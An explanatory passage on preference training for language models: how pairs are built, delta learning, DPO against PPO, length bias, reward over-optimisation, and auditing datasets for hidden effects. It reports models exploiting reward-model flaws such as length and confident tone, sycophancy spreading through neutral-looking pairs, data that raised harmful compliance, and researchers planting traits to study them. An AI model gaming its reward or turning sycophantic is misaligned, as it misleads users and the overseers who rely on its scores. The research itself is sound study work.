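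Preference data on a skill does not necessarily improve that skill. Lambert and colleagues made preference pairs for the maths and coding prompts they had built from descriptions of people. Neither set improved results on its target tests, and both slightly lowered the overall average, so the team left them out.

Pairs about precise instructions worked better. The team had GPT-4o rewrite prompts that contained constraints, loosening one constraint in each. For example, a request for a packing list in exactly three paragraphs might become a request for a packing list of any length. An answer to the new prompt might then have five paragraphs. The team used that answer as the rejected response to the original prompt, and an answer written for the full set of constraints as the chosen one. This produced the 19,890 pairs in the last row of the table above, which clearly raised the model's score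 on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints.

The team made other pairs by adding constraints to ordinary prompts and sending them through the usual pipeline, which doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer obeys the constraints. The team generated more than 66,000 such pairs and checked the chosen answers with a program, and only about 26,000 passed. In the remaining pairs, roughly 60% of the total, the answer that GPT-4o rated highest had broken a constraint. Perhaps all four answers had broken one, or high ratings for other aspects had outweighed the failure.

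Training on the 26,000 verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only about one point and slightly lowered the overall average. This is surprising because the constraints were of the same types as those in the test. It may be because the program checked only the chosen answers. If the rejected answer also meets the constraint, the pair has a correct label but contains no example of breaking the constraint. The pairs made from loosened prompts are designed to include such an example.

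Using both sets gave the best IFEval score but a slightly lower average. The team therefore kept the pairs from loosened prompts for the smaller model and added the 65,530 unverified pairs. Many chosen answers in the unverified set probably break the constraints in their prompts.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The Tülu 3 pipeline uses strong models both to write answers and to judge them. Geng and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They hypothesized that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even though imitating the weak answer would make the model worse. They call the difference in quality between the two answers the "delta."

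They first removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that was about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Instruction tuning on the remaining chosen answers lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model, from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with its rejected alternative, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

A second experiment used the number of bold section headings in place of quality. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After instruction tuning on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones, it averaged 81.1, and almost every word was a heading. The average was 1.1 when DPO favored the two-heading answers instead, and 6.1 when both answers had three headings.

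The model had learned to write more headings rather than to aim for three. This helps explain how a model can become better than the answers it learns from. It also shows a danger of DPO, which can exaggerate any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including unintended ones.

For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and used Tülu 3's prompts. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and the next smaller model in its family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge looked at them. The table gives the results on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

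| Preference pairs | Score of the model behind the chosen answers | Score of the model behind the rejected answers | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 44.4 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 66.2 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | – | – | 84.2 |

The first pair of Qwen models gives the clearest evidence. The model that wrote the chosen answers scored almost ten points lower on school maths than the SFT model, yet training on the pairs raised the SFT model's score by 3.8 points. Pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models raised the average across all 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's pairs. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the Qwen data 3.98 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those in Tülu 3's data.

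The SFT model had already learned from GPT-4o's answers during instruction tuning, so the experiment shows only that this model could do without stronger models during the preference stage.

Model size was a rough but effective label. GPT-4o's labels matched it on 80.5% of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead, the average score was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone.

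### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues measured the effect of the quality gap by making datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Scores improved as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered when they came from a model much weaker than the model being trained. Once they came from a model about as capable as the one being trained, better answers added little.

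The model got worse with two pairings, in which Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the chosen answers and the 14B or 32B version wrote the rejected ones. During training, the model became less likely to write either answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that even the rejected answers were much better than the model's own, so training pushed it away from good behaviour. If so, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers matters most only when both are at a suitable level for the model.

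Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model corresponds to a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. Call the cosine a₀ for the model in training, a₁ for the source of the chosen labels and a₂ for the source of the rejected labels. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the model is very likely to improve if

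(a₁ − a₂) × (1 − a₀²) > a₀ × noise

where "noise" measures how far the difference between the two sources reinforces the model's existing errors.

Suppose a₁ is 0.3, a₂ is 0.1 and a₀ is 0.6, so both sources are worse than the model being trained. The left side is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, and the model improves if the noise is below about 0.21. If a₀ is 0.9, the left side falls to 0.038 and the noise limit falls to about 0.04. A better model therefore gains less from the same pair of sources and tolerates less noise.

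The proof suggests that noise is usually low, because in a space with many dimensions the sources' errors rarely align with the model's. That assumption is less reliable for two language models that differ consistently in style.

### How Olmo 3's pairs were built

Ai2's post-training datasets for Olmo 3 are called Dolci. For the Think model, Ettinger and colleagues made 200,000 preference pairs, using Qwen3 32B to write the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones. Both models wrote out their reasoning, which few open models did at the time, so it was hard to assemble a varied pool of models. Training Olmo to imitate Qwen3 32B had also stopped helping, so the team needed the contrast with a worse answer.

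Long reasoning takes a lot of compute to generate, so the team first compared mixtures of prompts using ordinary short answers. It then generated reasoning for the three best mixtures and kept the best one.

Training on the pairs with DPO improved some skills but not others. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Think model's score on the 2024 problems from AIME, a maths competition, from 69.6 to 74.6, and its AlpacaEval chat score from 43.9 to 50.6. But scores fell on two tests of following constraints, from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval and from 30.0 to 28.3 on IFBench. After reinforcement learning, which included constraint prompts, the IFEval score reached 88.2.

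Because the Instruct model doesn't write out its reasoning, many more models could supply answers for its preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues combined size-based pairs with pairs labelled by an LLM judge, and report that each kind added gains that the other did not.

Like instruction tuning on other models' answers, DPO on Qwen's answers can teach Olmo to introduce itself as Qwen. For the Think pairs, the team therefore filtered out chosen answers that contained other developers' names or unsuitable topics. It left the rejected answers unfiltered because their faults could provide useful contrast. For example, a rejected answer that claims to come from Qwen may teach Olmo not to make that claim.

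A search for names can't detect subtler habits, such as a tendency to agree with users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this tendency can spread through pairs that look neutral.

### Why one pair of models may not be enough

When the same model writes every chosen answer, all its habits become clues to the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how useful one such clue can be. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q. Someone who sees only whether each answer has bullet points can guess which is chosen with accuracy

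½ + ½ × |p − q|

If p is 80% and q is 30%, the accuracy is 75%. The guesser doesn't need to read a word of either answer.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this bias, and overall averages can conceal it. If the larger model uses more bullet points than the smaller one in maths and fewer in chat, their overall shares may match even though bullet points still predict the label within each subject. A varied pool of models weakens this link because a model that often uses bullet points wins some comparisons and loses others. Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model family in UltraFeedback for this reason.

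To test the effect, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The original answers came from many models, and an LLM judge chose between them. They replaced these answers with ones from a single pair of models and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They tried five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

| Training data for OLMo 2 1B | Change in IFEval | Change in GSM8K | Change in average of four tests |
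|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | +7.79 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| Single pairs, averaged | −0.31 | +0.50 | −0.14 |

Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data. When the researchers used more than two models to write the answers, but still labelled each answer by the size of the model that wrote it instead of using a judge, most of the trained models recovered part of the lost improvement.

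This contradicts the results of Geng and colleagues, who matched the OLMo 2 preference data with data from a single pair of models when training the 7-billion-parameter model (55.0 against 54.8). The two studies used different prompts and trained mostly different models. Curci and colleagues also did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues. They did test Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the pair used to make the Think data for Olmo 3, but they used it to train a much weaker model.

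The evidence supports a limited version of delta learning. A stronger model can learn from weak answers, but a large gap in quality between paired answers doesn't guarantee that it will learn quality rather than style. Mixing size-based pairs with judged answers from several models, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3 Instruct, should reduce that risk.

### Five open datasets compared

Each of these projects tested its data with its own models and settings, so their results are hard to compare. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same models on five public datasets with identical settings. The datasets were Tülu 3's preference mixture, UltraFeedback, Nvidia's human-labelled HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs, and a general mixture called ORPO. The table gives the average over 14 tests for two models that had first gone through Tülu 3's instruction tuning:

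| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Tülu 3's mixture was the best of the five and also came first on six other models. Its size may partly explain this, because the comparison did not hold the number of pairs constant. HelpSteer's low score is therefore weak evidence against human labels. The dataset is small, many of its pairs contain answers of similar quality, and an LLM judge rated about 35% of its prompts as average or worse.

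The averages also hide how specialised a dataset can be. Code-Preference-Pairs raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

Djuhera and colleagues then scored the answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In all the datasets except Code-Preference-Pairs, its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. The researchers describe many of the remaining pairs as misaligned, but the two answers in some may be about equally good, and the reward model has its own biases.

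They used these scores to build the last entry in the table, UltraMix. They kept pairs with good prompts and labels that the reward model confirmed, then removed duplicates and pairs whose chosen answers scored low. These 170,000 pairs produced a slightly higher average score than Tülu 3's mixture, but lower scores in coding and instruction following. They then added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, and then 3,000 that involved reasoning or requests for information. The final 190,000 pairs beat Tülu 3's mixture on all eight models, with 30% fewer pairs.

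Part of that advantage may be specific to the benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues chose the additions after seeing where the first version scored poorly, then measured the improvement on the same benchmarks. Results from the six additional models show that the gain doesn't depend on one base model, but they come from those benchmarks too. A fairer estimate would need benchmarks that weren't used to choose the data, like the ones Lambert and colleagues set aside while developing Tülu 3.

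## Training on preference pairs

A developer can use preference pairs in two main ways. It can train a reward model on them and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the language model's responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Or it can train the language model on the pairs directly with DPO, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3. In theory both methods lead to the same model, but in practice they differ in cost and results. Either can raise a model's scores without improving its quality.

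### The reward model and the price of drifting

For a given prompt, call the chosen answer c and the rejected answer r, and let s(c) and s(r) be the reward model's scores for them. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalty that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(s(c) − s(r))

averaged over all pairs, where σ is the logistic function and log is the natural logarithm.

The next step changes the language model. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) the probability under the starting model, usually the SFT model, which stays frozen as a reference. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise

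average score − β × KL

over the answers that the new model writes. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. This is the InstructGPT penalty again, averaged over answers. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

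To reach this goal, PPO uses another network, the value model, which predicts from each partial answer how much reward to expect. If the answer earns more than predicted, PPO makes its tokens more likely, and otherwise less likely. PPO also removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set limit, typically 20%, in one update. The developer therefore has to run four models: the one in training, the reference, the reward model and the value model.

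### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the goal above has a known best solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(s(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two answers are possible, the starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and they score 1 and 0. The best model then gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73% when β is 1 and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

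For real text nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. But the formula can be rearranged to give the score:

s(y) = β × log(π*(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + β × log Z

Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same for c and r. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between their scores, and there Z cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

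loss = −log σ(β × log(π(c) ÷ π₀(c)) − β × log(π(r) ÷ π₀(r)))

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is calculated from the probabilities that the model being trained and a fixed reference model assign to two existing answers. This requires no reward model, value model or newly generated answers. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and is weighted more heavily when the model ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

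Fitting a reward and then finding its best model is equivalent to fitting the best model directly, because every reward has exactly one best model, and that model determines the reward, apart from an amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward written in terms of its best model can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry formula.

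The result assumes that raters' choices fit that formula, that the pairs contain enough information to determine the reward, and that both methods reach their best solution. The first assumption fails whenever raters' preferences are circular, and every dataset covers only a small fraction of the possible answers. The proof shows that DPO has a sensible objective, but training runs with the two methods can still produce different models.

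### A worked example, and what fixed pairs leave out

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-probability ratio is +4 for a chosen answer of 200 tokens and −2 for a rejected answer of 100 tokens. The model is now about 55 times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen answer (e⁴ ≈ 55), and about a seventh as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the scores are 0.4 and −0.2. The gap is 0.6, so the implied chance that a rater would pick the chosen answer is σ(0.6), or about 65%. At the start of training, both ratios were 0, so the chance was 50%.

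The result depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. Log ratios of −1 and −7 also give 65%, even though the model is then less likely to write either answer than it was at the start of training. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the pairs contain no information about their quality.

PPO has a partial safeguard against drift. If the model moves towards a new kind of answer, it will sooner or later generate one during training, and the reward model will score it. The score may be wrong, but the new behaviour gets some feedback. DPO trains only on answers that existed before training began, so it provides no feedback on new behaviour.

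PPO can also use prompts without labels, since the reward model scores the answers, whereas DPO needs a labelled pair for every prompt. The original DPO recipe also assumes that the starting model wrote both answers in each pair. When another model wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training on the chosen answers, which brings the reference model closer to the data. In most of Tülu 3's pairs, other models wrote both answers.

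### Dividing by length

In the example, a ratio of +4 over the chosen answer's 200 tokens means that each token became about 2% more likely on average, and a ratio of −2 over the rejected answer's 100 tokens means that each became about 2% less likely. The change per token is the same size, but the chosen answer accounts for two thirds of the gap because it is twice as long.

If the model makes every token in both answers 2% more likely, the ratios become +4 and +2, and DPO's probability for the chosen answer becomes 55%. The loss falls because the chosen answer is longer, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. This happens repeatedly in a dataset where most chosen answers are longer.

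Length-normalised DPO divides each ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, written |c| and |r|:

loss = −log σ((β ÷ |c|) × log(π(c) ÷ π₀(c)) − (β ÷ |r|) × log(π(r) ÷ π₀(r)))

Because the divided ratios are tiny, β has to be much larger. With β at 5, the original example gives 5 × 4 ÷ 200 = 0.1 for the chosen answer and 5 × (−2) ÷ 100 = −0.1 for the rejected one. The gap of 0.2 gives a probability of about 55%. The drop from 65% has no meaning in itself because it depends on the two values of β. Both answers now contribute equally to the gap, so if every token in both becomes 2% more likely, the probability is exactly 50%.

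After the division, Z no longer cancels when the two answers have different lengths, so the proof of equivalence doesn't apply to this version.

Lambert and colleagues chose it for Tülu 3 because they expected it to reduce the length bias in human and model preferences, and because it did best in a trial. They trained an early version of the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with several methods:

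| Method | Settings tried | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, also divides by length but drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set margin. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but nothing in the loss penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. The Tülu 3 team saved much of the same memory by calculating the reference model's probabilities once before training and storing them.

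Length-normalised DPO was the only method to beat the SFT model, but the team also tried it six times. With the same learning rate and three passes through the data as ordinary DPO, it scored between 46.8 and 55.7, depending on β. It beat the SFT model only with a lower learning rate (56.1) or a single pass (57.3), and the team reports no run of ordinary DPO with either change. The trial was a reasonable basis for choosing a recipe, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing by length.

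Training settings can matter as much as the method. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave a score 1.6 points higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ did when training on one mixture of pairs, but 3.2 points lower on another. Comparing datasets at a single learning rate may therefore favour whichever dataset suits that rate.

### Which part of preference training matters most

The original evidence for DPO came from models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best. In direct comparisons between the two methods, people chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no proper PPO comparison because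 they couldn't get useful answers from the public PPO model they tried.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader test. They began with the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model and varied four things: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts PPO uses during training. They measured each result on 11 benchmarks and averaged the scores over six categories. The best version of each step built up as follows:

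| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Add DPO on UltraFeedback | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| Replace DPO with PPO, same pairs | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Enlarge the reward model from 13B to 70B | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Add more maths and coding prompts | 62.8 | 62.4 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. With DPO alone, average scores across 14 datasets ranged from 51.5 (votes from Chatbot Arena) to 61.0 (UltraFeedback with separate scores for each aspect). The labels seemed to matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Subsets of UltraFeedback with answers from weak, middling and strong models gave average scores of 57.5, 58.1 and 57.3.

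Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average, with larger gains in coding (2.9), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain part of the gain. Choosing prompts to suit the target task helped when there was only one target. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the score on that maths test rose from 46% to 62%.

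The ranking depends on how widely each component varied. The comparison included 14 datasets, some of which made the model worse, but only two algorithms, both of which worked well. The two best datasets differed by 0.7 points, less than the 1.2 points gained by switching to PPO on UltraFeedback. The ranking is therefore better evidence for avoiding bad data than for ignoring the choice of algorithm.

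PPO also takes much longer to run than DPO, so its advantage has to be large enough to justify the extra time. Ivison and colleagues needed about three days for a PPO run and nine hours for DPO. In the Tülu 3 project, PPO took 28 hours on two machines and DPO took four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. PPO scored slightly below DPO in that project, but the team trained its reward model only once and didn't tune it. A small project can use the time it saves with DPO to test more data, which was the better use of time in these experiments.

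### Training on one kind of preference after another

By 2025, open projects such as Olmo 3 were using DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence, so it became important in practice to know how well a model keeps what it learned in an earlier stage. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two rounds of DPO that had different goals. Their accuracy measure is the share of pairs for which training widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so 50% means no net change.

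The result depended on the goals and their order. On HH-RLHF, accuracy for helpfulness fell from 66.1% to 55.4% after a second round of training on harmlessness. In the reverse order, accuracy for harmlessness fell less, from 67.0% to 61.4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with much clearer labels, accuracy for harmlessness was 95.6% before a round on helpfulness and 95.9% after.

The average could be stable even if results worsened on some pairs and improved on others. The updates for the two goals were nearly perpendicular, so they mostly did not cancel each other directly, and Bhandari and colleagues suspect a more indirect drift. All of these figures come from the probabilities of existing answers, so they don't show whether the model's own answers became less helpful or less safe. A developer would have to test that separately.

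### When answers mainly get longer

The most visible side effect of preference training is longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from preferences in three settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the improvement in reward. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model in later comparisons of answer quality. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which easily picked up a bias toward length from the preference data.

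A higher reward or win rate is therefore weak evidence of any improvement other than length unless someone has checked the length, though longer responses may still be useful.

Researchers can detect the problem by tracking the average length of the model's answers during training and measuring the gain in reward among answers of similar length. If the average reward rises by 0.6 during training, but by only 0.1 when new answers are compared with old ones of the same length, then most of the gain came from writing more. Some tests of chat quality similarly correct for length in their published scores.

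*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and similar methods, reports that penalizing length during training changed the tradeoff between win rate and distance from the starting model. The penalty did not stop win rates from falling when training went too far, and may have made the fall worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the starting model during training, relied more on simple features such as length.

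### Over-optimisation

A bias towards length is only one of the flaws in a reward model that a language model can exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage from such flaws develops during optimisation. Human labels at the scale they needed would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against a smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

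They tried PPO and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

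reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b how quickly it fades. For best-of-n the peak is at d = a ÷ 2b. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the curve looks like this:

| Answers per prompt | KL distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing among 16 answers gives 90% of the possible gain, and choosing among 60,000 is worse than choosing among 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

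Random error explains only part of the curve. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally, about half of any gain in the score reflects higher quality. The gold score would rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but it would never fall. The fall must have another cause, such as answers so unusual that the reward model's errors are no longer random.

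Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The KL penalty slowed training, much like stopping early, but didn't raise the gold score at any given KL distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether it has the same problem. The later study of DPO-type methods found that it does. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

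How far a developer can safely go depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

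where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. The formula fitted their results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. More distance stops helping once K passes log M, and more data helps very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 3.0 to 3.6, a gain of about 17% for 30 times the labels. These are results about imitating another model's judgements. People are less consistent than a gold model, and more labels may also add new kinds of prompts, which the formula treats only crudely.

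The reward that training maximises keeps rising during over-optimisation, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Detection requires plotting a measure of quality that the model was not trained on against KL distance or training time. Real projects have no gold model to provide this measure, but a varied set of benchmarks can partly replace one. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO for three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but the IFEval score peaked after half a pass and the GSM8K score after one. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2 and had also labelled the reward model's training data, so the benchmark measured something close to what PPO was optimising.

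### When a more accurate reward model doesn't help

Developers choosing a reward model usually look at its accuracy on a test such as RewardBench, but a model that classifies preference pairs more accurately may be no better for training a language model. Lambert and Calandra argued in 2023 that accuracy is the wrong target, and they call this problem objective mismatch. *Lecture 8* traces the idea to robotics, where a model that predicts a machine's movements more accurately can still be worse for controlling it.

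Ivison and colleagues provide a direct test. They compared four reward models on RewardBench, on best-of-16, and by the average score of the language model after PPO:

| Reward model and its data | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed datasets | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed datasets | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

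The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, almost 19 points above the lowest, produced the worst of the four language models. The differences after PPO are small and each comes from one run, so the exact order may be due to chance. But if RewardBench accuracy carried over to training, a 19-point advantage should have been visible in the results.

Accuracy counts all of a reward model's errors equally, whatever their kind. Suppose two reward models each get 10% of pairs wrong, one through scattered mistakes and the other by always erring in favour of confident answers. Reinforcement learning can exploit the second far more easily, because the model in training can raise its score on every prompt by sounding confident. A fixed test also contains answers from other models, whereas the reward model must judge answers from the model in training, which change as it learns.

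Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025 to make the test more informative. It uses new prompts from people and mostly asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers instead of two, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Their scores correlated well with best-of-n results but predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably, particularly when the reward model and the language model came from different base models.

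Objective mismatch therefore shows up only in the finished language model. Best-of-n on the language model's own answers is a check that takes less compute, and in the table above it identified the reward model that worked best with PPO. But it ranked the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on mixed data above the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, and PPO reversed that order.

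## Checking what a preference dataset will teach

People found most of the faults described so far only after training and testing a model. A preference dataset acts as a set of instructions for the model, but nobody has read all of its hundreds of thousands of pairs. Developers usually judge a dataset by whether average benchmark scores rise, but scores can rise while the model learns something nobody wanted.

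DPO on 378,341 pairs raised OLMo 2 7B's score on GSM8K, a maths test, from 53.8 to 72.5 and its IFEval score from 65.2 to 70.9. It also cut the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refused from 14.4% to 6.8%. But Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that the same training had raised the model's compliance with one class of harmful requests from near zero to 7.63%. Standard safety tests missed this because they don't include that class.

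Models can learn some unwanted behavior from how developers assemble the data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that post-training data consists of separate chunks, each with its own phrasing and format, and that a model can learn to react to the format. In one case, models rejected true facts when a question had a particular form.

People who read a dataset may still fail to predict what it will teach a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for small instruction-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. In 63% of trials on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 86% for a leading language model and 50% for guessing. Ordinary data may be easier to judge,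 since this search favoured hidden effects.

### Predicting changes from the model's internal features

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, calls predictive data debugging. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that translates a language model's internal activity into a few active "features" out of a large set. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture.

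The main version of the method has five steps:

1. Run both answers in every pair through the SFT model and record which features are active in each.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, because a single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen.
4. Within each group of pairs, measure whether a concept appears more often in the chosen answers or the rejected ones.
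5. Keep the differences that point the same way in two separate halves of the data, and have a language model describe them for a person to check.

For the measurement in step 4, a pair scores +1 for a feature that is active only in the chosen answer, −1 for one active only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. Bhalla and colleagues average these scores over related features and calculate

difference = average score inside the group − average score outside it

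In an invented example, refusal features appear only in the rejected answer in 60% of pairs about medical advice, and only in the chosen answer in 10%. The average difference, chosen minus rejected, is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. If the average for all other pairs is −0.05, subtracting it leaves −0.45, so the prediction is that training will reduce refusals on medical questions in particular. The subtraction matters because chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

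A second version first groups similar prompts, then looks for concepts that separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones in each group. This can distinguish a dataset that favours refusing dangerous requests from one that favours refusing ordinary requests for advice.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference data of about 260,000 pairs, and compared the model's answers before and after. The main version predicted the changes in features with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The version that starts from prompts reached 0.58. Its groups often contain only about 0.1% of the data (260 pairs), which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

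An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the prediction and the measurement used the same features. The result doesn't show that the method would predict 90% of the changes users would notice, or that it would predict changes on prompts unlike those in the training data.

### Planted faults

Bhalla and colleagues also planted known faults in the training data. They rewrote answers to 5% of the instruction-tuning prompts to show a trait, such as overconfidence, excessive cheerfulness or a habit of mentioning goblins. For 5% of the preference prompts, they made new pairs in which only the chosen answer had the trait. The model learned every trait, and it mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, including those on unrelated subjects.

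They then tried four ways to stop the model from learning the trait:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or the individual tokens, that show the trait.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, so that the model learns to show it only on request.
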